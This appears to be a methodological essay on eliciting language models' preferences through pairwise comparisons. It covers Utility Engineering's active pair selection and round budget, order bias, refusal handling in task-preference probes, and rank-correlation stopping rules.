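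After the last round, the researcher can add *pseudolabels*. If the fitted utilities predict the winner of an unasked pair with enough confidence, the software records that prediction as if the model had given it, then fits the utilities again. If the fit gives x a 95% chance of being chosen over y and the software records a certain win for x, the next fit moves their utilities further apart. Because pseudolabels contain no new answers from the model, they shouldn't count as evidence for the ranking.

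### Why near-ties, and why limit the comparisons

The algorithm looks for near-ties because their answers are hard to predict. A model that prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact will choose the kayak almost every time, whatever the exact utilities, so twenty answers about that pair barely change the fit, but twenty answers about a kayak and a horse can change which ranks higher. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues describe the same reasoning in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. In research on human preferences, active learning has become popular as a way to ask about the most informative comparisons first.

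In the early rounds, the fitted utilities that determine which outcomes are "close" may be badly wrong, but comparing close outcomes helps to correct them. Suppose the first fit places the horse too high because the two outcomes it was compared with happened to be unpopular. The algorithm then pairs the horse with outcomes that are actually better, the horse loses, and the next fit moves it down.

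The condition on comparison counts spreads the questions more evenly across outcomes. Without it, most questions would go to the middle of the list. If the utilities follow a normal curve, an outcome at the centre has about seven times as many close neighbours as one two standard deviations away, so the centre would supply most of the near-ties in every round. Outcomes further out could be left with little more than their two starting comparisons. The limit is relative, so an outcome can keep receiving comparisons as long as the others do too.

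The limit does not protect every outcome, because a pair has to meet both conditions. If utilities are normally distributed, the outcomes in the closest 10% of pairs differ by less than 0.18 standard deviations. The top outcome of 500 is on average about 0.3 standard deviations above the second, so it may have no neighbour that close. All its pairs then fail the first condition, however few comparisons it has had. Its comparisons come from the starting graph, from early rounds in which its utility was misestimated, and from any random pairs used to fill a batch. The most liked and most disliked outcomes may therefore have the fewest comparisons, and they are often the ones a study reports.

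Near-ties also make the comparison graph more like a chain. If each link spans at most 0.18 standard deviations, it takes at least 23 links to get from two standard deviations below the mean to two above it, and errors accumulate along the way. The random starting pairs provide some longer links and help estimate the item variances, for which near-ties are of little use.

### Seventeen rounds for every model

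The number of rounds comes from a formula:

T = ⌊2N log₂N / κ⌋

Here N is the number of outcomes, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 500 outcomes, 2N log₂N is 8,965, and dividing by 500 and rounding down gives 17 rounds. With the starting graph, the total is 9,000 pairs, close to the 8,965 that Mazeika and colleagues report. This is about 7% of all possible pairs. Each outcome has about 36 partners, and each model must give about 180,000 answers.

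The formula resembles the one for the number of comparisons needed to sort a list. Merge sort puts N items in order with at most about N log₂N comparisons if every answer is reliable, so this budget allows roughly twice as many. Doubling the list to 1,000 outcomes multiplies the number of comparisons by 2.2, while the number of possible pairs quadruples.

The formula does not depend on the answers, so a model that answers almost at random gets the same 17 rounds as GPT-4o. The algorithm has no convergence test. It does not check whether the order has stopped changing, as rules based on rank correlation do, or whether the estimated errors are small, as rules from sequential statistics do.

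With a fixed number of rounds, the researcher knows beforehand how many comparisons to collect, and collection can't end early because two successive rankings happened to agree. Every model also supplies the same amount of data, which matters when comparing how well utilities describe different models. But finishing round 17 is not evidence that the ranking has settled.

The paper's sensitivity tests don't show whether the estimates had converged either. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the temperature, the fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed correlated above 0.99. GPT-4o's means were somewhat more sensitive to the number of answers per prompt. Both tests vary how the model answers a given pair, but convergence depends on the number of pairs. Comparing the rankings after rounds 12, 15 and 17 would show whether the order was still changing. This would need no extra answers, because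 the algorithm already refits in every round.

### How well the utilities fit

Mazeika and colleagues judged the fit by its accuracy on held-out pairs, counting the model's majority choice in each pair as the correct answer. They drew these test pairs at random. Pairs picked by the algorithm would have been a much harder test, because it selects pairs whose outcomes are hard to predict.

GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of the test pairs. More capable models tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Utility Engineering also ran the same procedure on a simulated model that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip. Its accuracy was only 50.3%, so the fitting does not create an order when the choices are random.

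Utility Engineering also reports confidence, the average share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair. GPT-4o reached 90.3% and the coin-flipper 58.7%. The coin-flipper's score is above 50% only because of chance. In twenty coin flips, the side that comes up more often gets 58.8% of them on average. A confidence of 60% therefore indicates almost no preference.

The text of Utility Engineering gives a rate of preference cycles below 1% for the largest models, but the value for GPT-4o is −1.61 on a log10 scale, or about 2.5%. Both rates are far below the 25% expected from random choices, since two of the eight possible results of comparing three outcomes in pairs are cycles.

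A ranking can predict 92% of random pairs correctly and still be unreliable about the exact order. Two outcomes drawn at random from 500 are 167 places apart on average, so most test pairs are easy. Suppose a ranking correctly predicts every pair more than 40 places apart and does no better than chance on the rest. Only 15% of pairs are that close, so it still scores 92%. We can't tell from the accuracy alone whether the models have no real preference in such close pairs, in which case no ranking could do better, or the ranking is wrong about them.

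How much this matters depends on the use. The paper's best-known results are *exchange rates*, which state how many units of one good a model values as much as a unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of N units of each good, then found the quantities at which two curves give equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Exchange rates depend on the distances between utilities and magnify errors in them. If ten times as many lives raise the utility by 1, an error of 0.3 in the height of one curve changes the exchange rate by a factor of two. Utilities can therefore be accurate enough to show that a model prefers curing a disease to receiving a mug, but too imprecise to give a reliable exchange rate.

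Utility Engineering also states that choosing pairs actively gives higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random. It gives no figure for the gain, so a researcher can't tell from the paper whether active selection saves half the comparisons or a few per cent.

### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the utilities depend on the form of the question. They had only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer the comparisons in seven languages, including English, Arabic and Korean. They also changed capitals, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. In each case, the fitted means correlated strongly between versions.

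In a fifth test, the researchers put the question at the end of long software-engineering logs and tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points as the logs grew. GPT-4o-mini's utilities barely drifted, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

*Utility Engineering* includes a set of random utilities as a baseline. These did not correlate with the real ones, which shows only that high correlations are not automatic. The paper's persona experiment, in which a model answered as various politicians, is more informative. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The procedure can therefore detect a change in preferences, which makes the agreement between languages and labels more convincing.

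Still, a Pearson correlation over such a varied list depends mostly on the extremes. If an asteroid impact stays at the bottom and large sums of money near the top, many neighbouring outcomes can swap places without lowering the correlation much. These tests support the broad order of the outcomes. Measuring how much of the remaining difference comes from the wording would also require the correlation between two runs with identical wording.

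### When the answer follows the order

After the first version of the paper appeared, readers objected that in several cases the order of the options influenced the answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that the effect exists but becomes rarer in larger models. In a sample of pairs where GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often chose "A" in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

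"Utility Engineering" explains this order effect as the models' only way to express indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever option is listed first. With $10,000 it picks the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it picks the car in both orders. On this view, order decides the answer only when the model has no preference, so the 50% share from averaging both orders is the correct measurement. As further evidence, the paper shows that for a wide range of models, the utilities predict held-out choices much better when the data combine both orders.

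*The Order Effect* (2025), a study of how input order changes model answers, has an example that fits this view well. When GPT-4o was asked who is smarter, a son who builds a Lego castle or a daughter who designs a Lego garden, it picked whichever child came first, though the question gave it no reason to prefer either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports more systematic evidence from newer open models that position mattered mainly when the options were close in utility.

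A simpler explanation could also account for these results: the model adds a fixed bonus to whichever option is labelled A. The bonus helps x in one order and y in the other, so combining the orders removes much of it and improves the fit. It can only overturn preferences smaller than itself, so it mainly affects choices between close options. A fixed bonus therefore predicts the same results as indifference, but it would hide real preferences.

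If GPT-4o is truly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, and prefers more money to less, it should choose $3,300 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, its habit of answering "A" is hiding a preference. The three amounts in the appendix are too far apart for this test. They show only that the order determines the answer somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

Researchers also disagree on whether the bias follows an option's label or its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews evidence that the letter "A" matters more than the first position, alongside studies that report a bias towards the most recent option. The distinction matters little for the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because its prompt always puts option A first and swapping the outcomes cancels either bias equally.

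Newer models still show order effects. In April 2026 @LechMazur (2026) published a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model changed its verdict when the order was swapped in 45% of the decisive cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. The two versions are nearly identical, so the rates would probably be lower for outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid. But the results show that greater ability does not remove order effects when the options are close, and the algorithm favors close pairs when it chooses what to compare.

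### What averaging does to these pairs

When a model chooses between two outcomes based on the order in which they appear, averaging over both orders produces a near-tie. If the model always answers "A", for example, each outcome wins ten of the twenty choices. A model that chooses at random produces the same split on average, so the fitted utilities don't distinguish order bias from random choice.

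If the cause is a fixed bonus, the choice formula shows how much preference the average loses. Let d be the gap in utility between x and y, with the variance of the difference set to 1, and let b be the bonus for option A. The model then picks x with probability Φ(d + b) when x comes first and Φ(d − b) when it comes second. The recorded share is the average of the two:

| True gap d | Share with no bonus | Share with b = 1 | Share with b = 3 |
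|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 92.0% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 92.1% |

The better outcome always keeps a share above 50%, so unlimited answers would give the correct order, but twenty often don't. At a gap of 0.5 and a bonus of 3, the answers split exactly ten to ten about 94% of the time. The bonus distorts distances more than it distorts the order. Converted back into gaps, the last two shares in the right-hand column become 0.20 and 1.41, so a gap of 4 looks seven times as large as a gap of 2.

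*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found this kind of dilution in real data on models choosing between texts. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written itself, the order of the options decided its choice on 72% of the items. Where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured the model-written text 83% of the time, but over all items the share was 63%. For descriptions by other models, the order decided 26% of the items, so averaging diluted the preference much less. Among the items decided by content, Llama liked its own descriptions as much as those of other models, although the averaged shares alone suggested that it liked its own less.

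Order bias can still have little effect on a whole ranking. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV judged pairs of political statements in both orders. The verdict changed in 8.8% of the pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, yet scores fitted to each order separately correlated at 0.982. The direction of the bias differed between the two studies, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

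Adaptive selection can make the problem worse. Each ten-to-ten split pulls two fitted utilities together, and the algorithm then selects unasked pairs among outcomes with similar utilities. If presentation order decides many of those pairs too, a growing share of the queries goes to questions that provide little information about preference. More rounds of the same kind would not help, because they would produce more ten-to-ten splits. The researcher already has the answers in both orders, so counting the pairs decided by order requires no new queries. A sharp rise in that count from one round to the next would suggest that further questions are adding little.

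## Task choices by Gemma and other open models (2026): utilities for thousands of tasks

Gilg and colleagues applied the method of *Utility Engineering* to tasks instead of outcomes, with a pool twelve times as large. They needed the utilities to train a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict a task's utility from the activations the model produces when it reads that task alone. If the utilities are wrong, the probe learns to predict the wrong values, so the rest of the project depends on a stable fit.

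Gilg first described the work in a research post, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which covers Google's Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The later paper covers Gemma again and adds Qwen-3.5-122B, with a smaller run of 1,000 tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. All four models have public weights, which the researchers needed in order to read the activations.

### A choice the model has to carry out

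In the post, the model sees two tasks in a prompt, with instructions to choose one and complete it, beginning its answer with "Task A:" or "Task B:". Its choice determines what it does next, such as writing a story or solving a problem, whereas in *Utility Engineering* the model only named the state of the world it preferred. The prompt also contains each task in full, so the choice depends less on what the model believes about the state of the world.

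The model completes one task either way, so its choice doesn't show how much effort it would spend to get the task it prefers. A commenter on the post also suggested that models may select a task in the same way that they produce any other text, in which case the probe may capture what is likely to come next in the answer. The utilities can't resolve this doubt, because they summarise the choices regardless of what caused them.

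Asking the model to act also adds a third possible result, refusal, which is much more likely when the task is to write instructions for a fraud than when it is to write a letter.

### The task pool

Both publications take their tasks from the same five sources. WildChat contains real users' requests to chatbots, Alpaca contains short instructions, MATH contains competition problems, BailBench contains harmful requests, and STRESS-TEST contains prompts that set values against each other. The post uses 10,000 tasks to train the probe and 4,000 new ones to test it. Gilg and colleagues use 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

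The comparisons for the test tasks came from a separate run. In a single run, an error in one task's utility would spread to the tasks compared with it, so training and test utilities would share errors. The probe could then score well partly by learning those errors.

Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction, and it avoids harmful requests and related topics. Its highest-ranked tasks in the paper include a comic story set in the television series *Outlander*, while a question about bribing disgruntled employees to leak information ranks near the bottom. Differences this large take few comparisons to measure. Two fiction prompts, or two requests about fraud, are much harder to rank.

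### Fifteen comparisons per task, or fifty

The post uses Mazeika and colleagues' method for selecting pairs and reports a budget of about 15 comparisons per task. Since each comparison involves two tasks, 10,000 tasks need 75,000 comparisons, or 0.15% of the nearly 50 million possible pairs. *Utility Engineering* compared each outcome with about 36 others and collected twenty answers per pair, or roughly 720 answers per outcome.

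A figure in the first version of Gilg and colleagues' paper gives 150,000 pairs, which could come from either of two calculations. The first multiplies 10,000 tasks by 15 comparisons each, but this counts every comparison twice, once for each task in it, so the real total would be 75,000. The second uses the budget formula from *Utility Engineering*, 2N log₂N, which gives 150,609 for a pool of 6,000 tasks. In that case, 150,000 is a true count of pairs, and each task has about 50 comparisons. The second reading fits the paper's own pool better, though the text confirms neither. The difference matters because going from 15 comparisons per task to 50 would cut the errors nearly in half.

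The post also describes the run on GPT-OSS-120B as "10,000 pairwise comparisons", which is probably a slip for 10,000 tasks. 10,000 comparisons would be only two per task, no more than the starting graph provides.

Even 15 comparisons determine a task's utility only roughly. With the variance of the utility difference set to 1, the standard error is 0.32 even if all 15 opponents are evenly matched with the task and their utilities are known exactly. When two tasks differ by that much, the model picks the one with higher utility only 63% of the time.

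Gilg appears not to have fitted a separate variance for each task. The formula in the post, Φ(μ(A) − μ(B)), has no task-specific variance term, so all tasks share the same variance, as in Thurstone's Case V. The paper likewise gives each task a single latent utility.

The "posterior σ" behind the paper's lists of favourite tasks doesn't contradict this. Gilg and colleagues use it to guard against fitting noise, which suggests it measures the error in μ rather than an item variance.

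### What the stability figures test

Gilg repeated the measurement three times with different random seeds, and the post reports that the utilities correlate at 0.94 with those of the original run. A new seed changes the starting pairs and the sampled answers, which in turn affect the pairs the algorithm picks later. The correlation therefore measures how reproducible the whole procedure is at that budget.

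If the errors in different runs are independent, a correlation of 0.94 between runs means that 6% of the variance in the fitted utilities is error. The typical error is then about a quarter of the utilities' standard deviation (√0.06 = 0.245), which would move a task in the middle of a list of 10,000 by about 1,000 places. If the utilities are normally distributed, two such runs would put roughly 89% of pairs in the same order. Twice as many comparisons would raise the correlation to about 0.97, so the ranking was still changing somewhat.

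The correlation also depends on how varied the tasks are. Suppose differences between topics account for 80% of the variance in the utilities. The other 20% is variance within topics, and 6 of those 20 percentage points are error, so the replication correlation for tasks on the same topic would be only 0.70. The utilities would then reliably show that Gemma prefers mathematics to fraud, but they would rank individual mathematics problems much less reliably.

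Repeating a run can't reveal mistakes that every run shares. All four runs used the same prompt and presumably treated refusals the same way, so any distortion from either would appear in all four and leave the correlation high.

When Gilg and colleagues dropped one of the five sources from the pool, the utilities of the remaining tasks correlated with the original ones at between 0.931 and 0.990, depending on which source they dropped. In a Thurstonian model, the gap in utility between two tasks doesn't depend on which other tasks are in the pool. A low correlation would have suggested that the gap does change with the pool, for instance because ordinary requests look more attractive beside harmful ones.

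These correlations are hard to compare with the 0.94 from the replication runs. If the reduced fit reuses the answers about the remaining tasks, the two fits share most of their errors, which raises the correlation. Removing a source can also lower it by narrowing the range of utilities. If leaving out the harmful requests reduced the standard deviation of the utilities by a fifth, a correlation of 0.94 between independent runs would drop to 0.91 even if the utilities of the other tasks didn't change.

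The other check tested whether Gemma might be in an unusual state when it has no instructions about its role. They added the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." before the tasks and measured the utilities of 200 tasks again. These correlated at 0.975 with the utilities from the run without the sentence, which makes an unusual state unlikely for Gemma. The 95% interval is 0.967 to 0.981, so the correlation depends little on which tasks were selected. But the sentence describes what Gemma does by default, so this is a mild test of sensitivity to wording, and it doesn't show what happens if the researcher rephrases the instruction to choose.

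The method can detect different preferences when a model's instructions change, as it did with the simulated politicians in *Utility Engineering*. In the post, prompts that gave Gemma a strong liking or dislike for subjects such as cheese or cats produced utilities that correlated at 0.11 with the default ones. In the paper, the correlation for an "evil" persona was −0.146. Both correlations are far too low for measurement noise to explain.

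### Random order with few comparisons

Gilg and colleagues randomise the order of the two tasks in each comparison, which cancels out a bias towards the first position over many comparisons but may not over 15. By chance alone, about 6% of tasks would come first in at least 11 of their 15 comparisons, and about 6% would come second that often. If Gemma favours the first task, utilities will be too high for the tasks that mostly came first and too low for those that mostly came second. A new seed reshuffles the orders, so this error lowers the replication correlation, whereas a distortion common to all runs would not.

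Balancing the order requires no extra comparisons. pairwiseLLM, a software package for ranking texts with a language model as the judge, picks the order that best evens out how often each text comes first. If it repeats a pair, it reverses the previous order. Its default model also estimates the advantage of coming first as an extra parameter, so that a text doesn't get credit for its place in the prompt.

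### Refusals

GPT-OSS-120B often declined to choose. The post gives refusal rates of about 35% for harmful requests, 34% for security and legal topics, and 26% for attempts to manipulate a model. Gilg suggests that these refusals distort the fitted utilities.

Suppose a model compares a harmful task with a harmless one 100 times. It picks the harmless task 60 times and the harmful one 5 times, and refuses 35 times. A Thurstonian model has only two possible results per comparison, so the researcher has to decide what to do with the refusals:

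| Treatment of the 35 refusals | Share for the harmful task | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 7.7% | 1.43 |
| Count them as losses for the harmful task | 5.0% | 1.64 |
| Count half for each task | 22.5% | 0.76 |

The largest gap is more than twice the smallest, though all three come from the same answers. The most common-sense option is to leave refusals out, as pairwiseLLM does when it logs refused comparisons but excludes them from the fit. This assumes that refusals carry no information about preference. If the model refuses because it objects to the harmful task, the fit ignores the clearest evidence of its dislike.

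Leaving out refusals also reduces the data. At a refusal rate of 35%, 15 comparisons become about 10, which increases the standard error by 24%. Active learning can make the loss worse. It pairs tasks with similar utilities, so it matches harmful tasks with one another, and a model is probably most likely to refuse when both requests are harmful. The tasks that are already hardest to measure then lose the most comparisons.

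A model could also write the required opening, "Task A:", and then decline to do the task. Software that reads only the label would record a win for A, although the model carried out neither task. Researchers need a rule for whether to count this as a choice or a refusal, and the rule matters most for the harmful tasks.

Refusals don't explain every poor result. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave like a sadist and trained a probe on the resulting utilities. The probe's predictions correlated with new utilities at 0.71, against about 0.94 for the default assistant. They attribute the drop partly to a smaller test set and partly to refusals caused by the fine-tuning. But the version they selected had a refusal rate of only 4%, which seems too low to account for much of the drop.

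### How noise limits a probe

The probe in the post is 77% accurate at predicting which of two tasks Gemma will choose. Gilg gives about 87% as the maximum, because the fitted utilities predict only that share of choices correctly, and a probe that reproduced them exactly would make the same mistakes.

Some of these mistakes come from errors in the utilities and some from Gemma, which doesn't always make the same choice. The replication correlation gives a rough estimate of each share. If the utilities are normally distributed and the test pairs are random, error-free utilities would predict just under 90% of the choices. Measurement error then accounts for only two or three of the missing 13 points, which more comparisons could recover, and Gemma's inconsistency accounts for the other ten or so, which they could not.

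Noise in the measured test utilities also lowers their correlation with the probe's predictions, which is 0.86 in the post, because no probe can predict that noise. If these utilities are as reliable as those in the replication runs, even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only √0.94 ≈ 0.97. Correcting for the noise would raise the Gemma probe's correlation to about 0.89, so most of the gap from a perfect correlation has other causes.

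The same calculation gives a lower limit on the reliability of other models' utilities. The Qwen probe in Gilg and colleagues' paper reaches a correlation of 0.943 on tasks it was not trained on, which implies that utilities from a repeated test run would correlate with the original ones at 0.89 or more (0.943²).

Errors in the training utilities have a different effect. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of tasks, so they make the probe less precise without biasing it, but the probe learns systematic errors. According to the post, the probe for GPT-OSS-120B predicted safety-related topics better when Gilg left them out of the training set. Gilg thinks this is because refusals make the utilities of these tasks noisy. But purely random noise would usually make the tasks less useful for training, not harmful. The result therefore suggests that refusals shift these utilities in a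 consistent direction, and a replication run would reproduce that shift.

### Stopping thresholds in practice

Neither the post nor Gilg and colleagues state a rank correlation or a level of pair agreement at which they stopped collecting comparisons. The post gives only the average budget. The settings in the project's public code may contain a rule that the text leaves out. The paper does use a correlation cut-off, but for choosing personas. The researchers treat two personas as too similar to include both if their utilities correlate above 0.75.

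pairwiseLLM does publish exact values. It ranks pieces of writing by quality, so its estimates describe the judged texts and not what the judge would like to do. It also uses a Bradley–Terry model. But the data have the same form as task choices, and the rule could be applied to them without changes.

For a list of N items, the software refits the model after every N/2 new comparisons, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 5,000. It compares each fit with the one two refits earlier and stops only if every condition holds. The stricter values below come from example code in pairwiseLLM's *Pairwise Comparison Tools for Large Language Model-Based Writing Evaluation* (2026), which sets up a run on 12 texts with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

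| Measure | Default | Stricter example |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ between the two rankings | at least 0.95 | at least 0.97 |
| Pearson's r between the two sets of estimates | at least 0.95 | at least 0.97 |
| Change in the standard deviation of the estimates | at most 10% | at most 8% |
| Reliability | at least 0.90 | at least 0.92 |

The first three conditions concern change between fits, while reliability uses only the latest fit. Reliability is the share of total variance that comes from differences between items rather than uncertainty about them. The software also checks for numerical convergence, meaning that its sampling algorithm has run cleanly.

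For most list lengths, the software uses Spearman's ρ to compare rankings that are two refits, or N comparisons, apart, where N is the number of items. Each comparison involves two items, so an item appears in only two new comparisons, on average, between those rankings. For the 6,000 tasks of Gilg and colleagues, the software would refit every 3,000 comparisons and compare rankings 6,000 comparisons apart.

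pairwiseLLM uses a second rank correlation to decide which pairs to ask about. A fast method called TrueSkill updates two items after every answer and guides the choice of pairs, while the slower Bradley–Terry fit uses all the answers together. Once the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 and reliability is at least 0.80, the software moves comparisons from distant pairs to near-ties. Both rankings come from the same answers, so this correlation measures whether two methods of analysis agree. It would stay high if the answers themselves were biased.

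The documentation describes meeting the final conditions as "an operational stopping rule, not proof that the ranking is correct". A run can also end without meeting them if it uses up its allotted attempts or no eligible pairs are left. The software records the conditions at every refit, so a researcher can check whether the ranking had settled before the run ended.

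## Stopping when the ranking stops changing: rank correlation and pair agreement thresholds

pairwiseLLM ends a run partly by comparing each fitted ranking with an earlier one. In its simplest form, a rule of this kind has four steps:

1. Collect a batch of comparisons and refit the utilities to all the answers so far.
2. Rank the items by utility, and compute Spearman's ρ and the fit-to-fit agreement A between this ranking and the previous one.
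3. If both reach their thresholds, say ρ ≥ 0.99 and A ≥ 0.95, count a pass. If either falls short, set the count back to zero.
4. Stop after a set number of passes in a row, perhaps three, or when the budget runs out.

The researcher chooses the thresholds, the number of passes and the batch size in advance. The batch size affects the stopping point as much as the thresholds do.

### The case for the rule

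The check needs no extra answers from the language model, and a computer can count the reversed pairs between two rankings of 6,000 tasks in less than a second. Rules that target the error in the ranking are often harder to apply. The ideal rule in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design for Rank Aggregation* (2017) stops once the expected number of misordered pairs is small enough, but the exact probabilities are too complicated, so the paper uses approximations. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) derives a stopping condition for finding the k best items and suggests checking it only occasionally in large problems, because it can take a lot of computation.

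Cautious methods may also save few comparisons. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tested an active ranking method that uses confidence bounds to decide which items still need comparing. Many pairs stayed unresolved, and the number of queries barely fell. With budgets from 8 to 256 comparisons, the method was about as accurate as counting wins, which is easier to run in parallel.

Rank measures also don't depend on the arbitrary unit of the utilities, which would make a rule such as "stop when no utility moves by more than 0.05" stricter in one fit than in another. And they don't require the true ranking, which nobody knows for a language model's preferences.

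The rule can also save queries, because the ranking stabilizes sooner for a model with clear preferences than for an erratic one. The formula in *Utility Engineering* gives every model the same 17 rounds, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also sets the number of comparisons in advance, with five rounds of five new partners per item.

A simple stopping rule can be right most of the time without guaranteeing a correct result. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) examined such a rule for the simpler problem of finding a single best option. The rule stops when the current leader has beaten every rival in a direct comparison. Across nine scenarios, that leader was also the sole winner on the full set of comparisons in 82.7–96.1% of runs. But with eleven or more options, a mathematical certificate covered at most 0.2% of these winners. Stopping when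 a whole ranking is stable likewise doesn't guarantee a good ranking, so the value of this approach depends on how often stable rankings are also good ones.

### Why two measures

Spearman's ρ can drop noticeably when a few items move far in the ranking. Pair agreement depends only on the number of reversed pairs, so one item jumping over 100 others lowers it as much as 100 separate swaps of neighbours.

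If the first of 500 ranked outcomes moves to the end and the others stay in order, only 499 of the 124,750 pairs reverse. Pair agreement A is then 0.996, but the rank correlation ρ drops to 0.988. If the list is instead cut into ten consecutive blocks of 50 and each block is randomly shuffled, ρ averages 0.990 and A averages 0.951. With thresholds of 0.99 for ρ and 0.96 for A, the first change fails only on ρ, and the second, at its average values, fails only on A.

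Pair agreement (A) adds to the rank correlation (ρ) mainly when the changes in ranking are uneven, for instance when one badly measured item jumps across the list or when the order is stable between groups but less stable within them. If the two sets of utilities follow a bivariate normal distribution, ρ determines A, so a second threshold is redundant. A ρ of 0.99, for example, then always corresponds to an A of about 0.957. Agreement is also easier to interpret, because 1 − A is the chance that two items picked at random have switched order.

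### What the thresholds allow

For normally distributed utilities, a standard result connects Pearson's r with Kendall's τ:

τ = (2/π) · arcsin(r)

The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, and the table applies this formula to two rankings of 6,000 tasks. The last column shows how far a task near the middle typically shifts between the two rankings.

| r | τ | Pairs reversed | Number of pairs | Typical move near the middle |
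|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 14.4% | 2.6 million | 1,070 places |
| 0.94 | 0.78 | 11.1% | 2.0 million | 830 places |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 10.1% | 1.8 million | 760 places |
| 0.98 | 0.87 | 6.4% | 1.1 million | 480 places |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 4.5% | 810,000 | 340 places |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 1.4% | 260,000 | 110 places |

A correlation of r = 0.99 still leaves about one pair in 22 reversed. Keeping 99% of pairs in order requires r to reach 0.9995. Most reversed pairs have similar utilities, so the reversals matter mainly for fine distinctions.

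High values of A and ρ are even easier to reach when the tasks fall into groups. Suppose the 6,000 tasks are divided equally among ten topics. Two rankings put the topics in the same order, but each orders the tasks within a topic at random. About a tenth of all pairs lie within a topic, and half of those are reversed by chance, so A is 0.95. For ρ, the average squared difference in rank between two random orders of 600 tasks is about 600²/6, so the formula gives 1 − (600/6,000)² = 0.99. On average, these rankings just pass both thresholds, although neither contains any information about which of two tasks on the same topic the model prefers.

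Gilg and colleagues assigned each of their tasks to one of 14 topics. If the topics were equal in size and perfectly separated, a random order within each topic would still give a ρ of 0.995 and an A of 0.964. Neither condition holds, so the real figures would be lower. With the topic labels, one can compute the correlation within each topic and require that to pass as well.

### Successive fits share their data

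The stopping rule compares two fits, and the second uses every answer that went into the first, so it shares most of the first fit's errors. If a task won three early comparisons by luck, both fits place it too high, and the rule counts this as agreement.

A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let the true utilities have variance V. After m comparisons per item, each estimate equals the true utility plus an error with variance s²/m, where s² is the noise in one comparison. The researcher then adds k comparisons per item, and the new estimate averages all m + k. The old errors remain in it, diluted by the new data. The correlation between the two sets of estimates is

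√( (V + s²/(m + k)) / (V + s²/m) )

With V = 1, s² = 10, m = 10 and k = 1, this is √(1.909/2) = 0.98. Two independent runs with ten comparisons per item would correlate at only V/(V + s²/m) = 0.5. Successive fits agree on 93% of pairs, which is the only one of these figures the researcher sees. Independent runs agree on 67% of pairs, and the earlier fit orders 75% of pairs correctly.

The formula also applies to a model with no preferences, like the simulated coin-flipper in *Utility Engineering*. V is then zero, and the correlation becomes √(m/(m + k)). After 50 comparisons per item, one more gives √(50/51) = 0.99. The ranking is stable because one new coin flip per item has little effect when added to 50 old ones. Rankings from independent runs would have a correlation of 0, however long the runs were.

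Suppose each batch adds two comparisons per item, as each round in *Utility Engineering* added two partners per outcome, and the researcher stops the first time that successive fits correlate at 0.99:

| Noise in one comparison | Comparisons per item at the stop | Correlation between two independent runs of that length | Pairs in the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² = 1, V = 1 | 12 | 0.92 | 91% |
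| s² = 10, V = 1 | 28 | 0.74 | 83% |
| Coin flips, V = 0 | 102 | 0 | no true order |

The first row roughly matches Gemma, whose utilities correlated at 0.94 between runs of about 15 comparisons per task in *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The rule works fairly well for such a model. For a noisier model, it requires more comparisons, but still far too few. With s² = 10, the rule stops at 28 comparisons per item, but matching the quality of the first row would take 120.

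The stopping point also depends on the batch size, because smaller batches add less new data that could change the ranking. If batches add one comparison per item instead of two, the run in the second row stops at 19 comparisons per item, and independent runs of that length would correlate at 0.66. A threshold therefore means little unless the researcher also states how much data was added between the two fits.

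Requiring several passes in a row guards only against passing by chance, because a ranking can still change a lot through steps that are each too small to fail the test. In the example with ten comparisons per item, the next three single-comparison steps give correlations of 0.977, 0.980 and 0.982. All three would pass a threshold of 0.97, but the first and last of these four fits correlate at 0.94, because correlations multiply in this model.

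These figures depend on simplifying assumptions: errors are independent between items, every item gets the same number of equally informative comparisons, earlier answers don't affect which pairs come next, and the model's preferences stay the same during the run. In practice, an error in one item's utility affects the estimated utilities of the items it was compared with, near-ties carry more information than lopsided pairs, and earlier answers determine which pairs come next.

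Gilg and colleagues repeated their fit with one source of tasks left out at a time, and the results suggest that real fits can depart considerably from the formula. Each refit reused all the stored comparisons between the remaining tasks and added no new ones. If the full fit has a replication correlation of 0.94 and each remaining task loses a quarter of its comparisons, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.99. Removing the mathematics problems, a quarter of the tasks, gave 0.935, and removing the Alpaca instructions, another quarter, gave 0.931. Only removing the harmful requests, a tenth of the tasks, left the correlation at 0.990.

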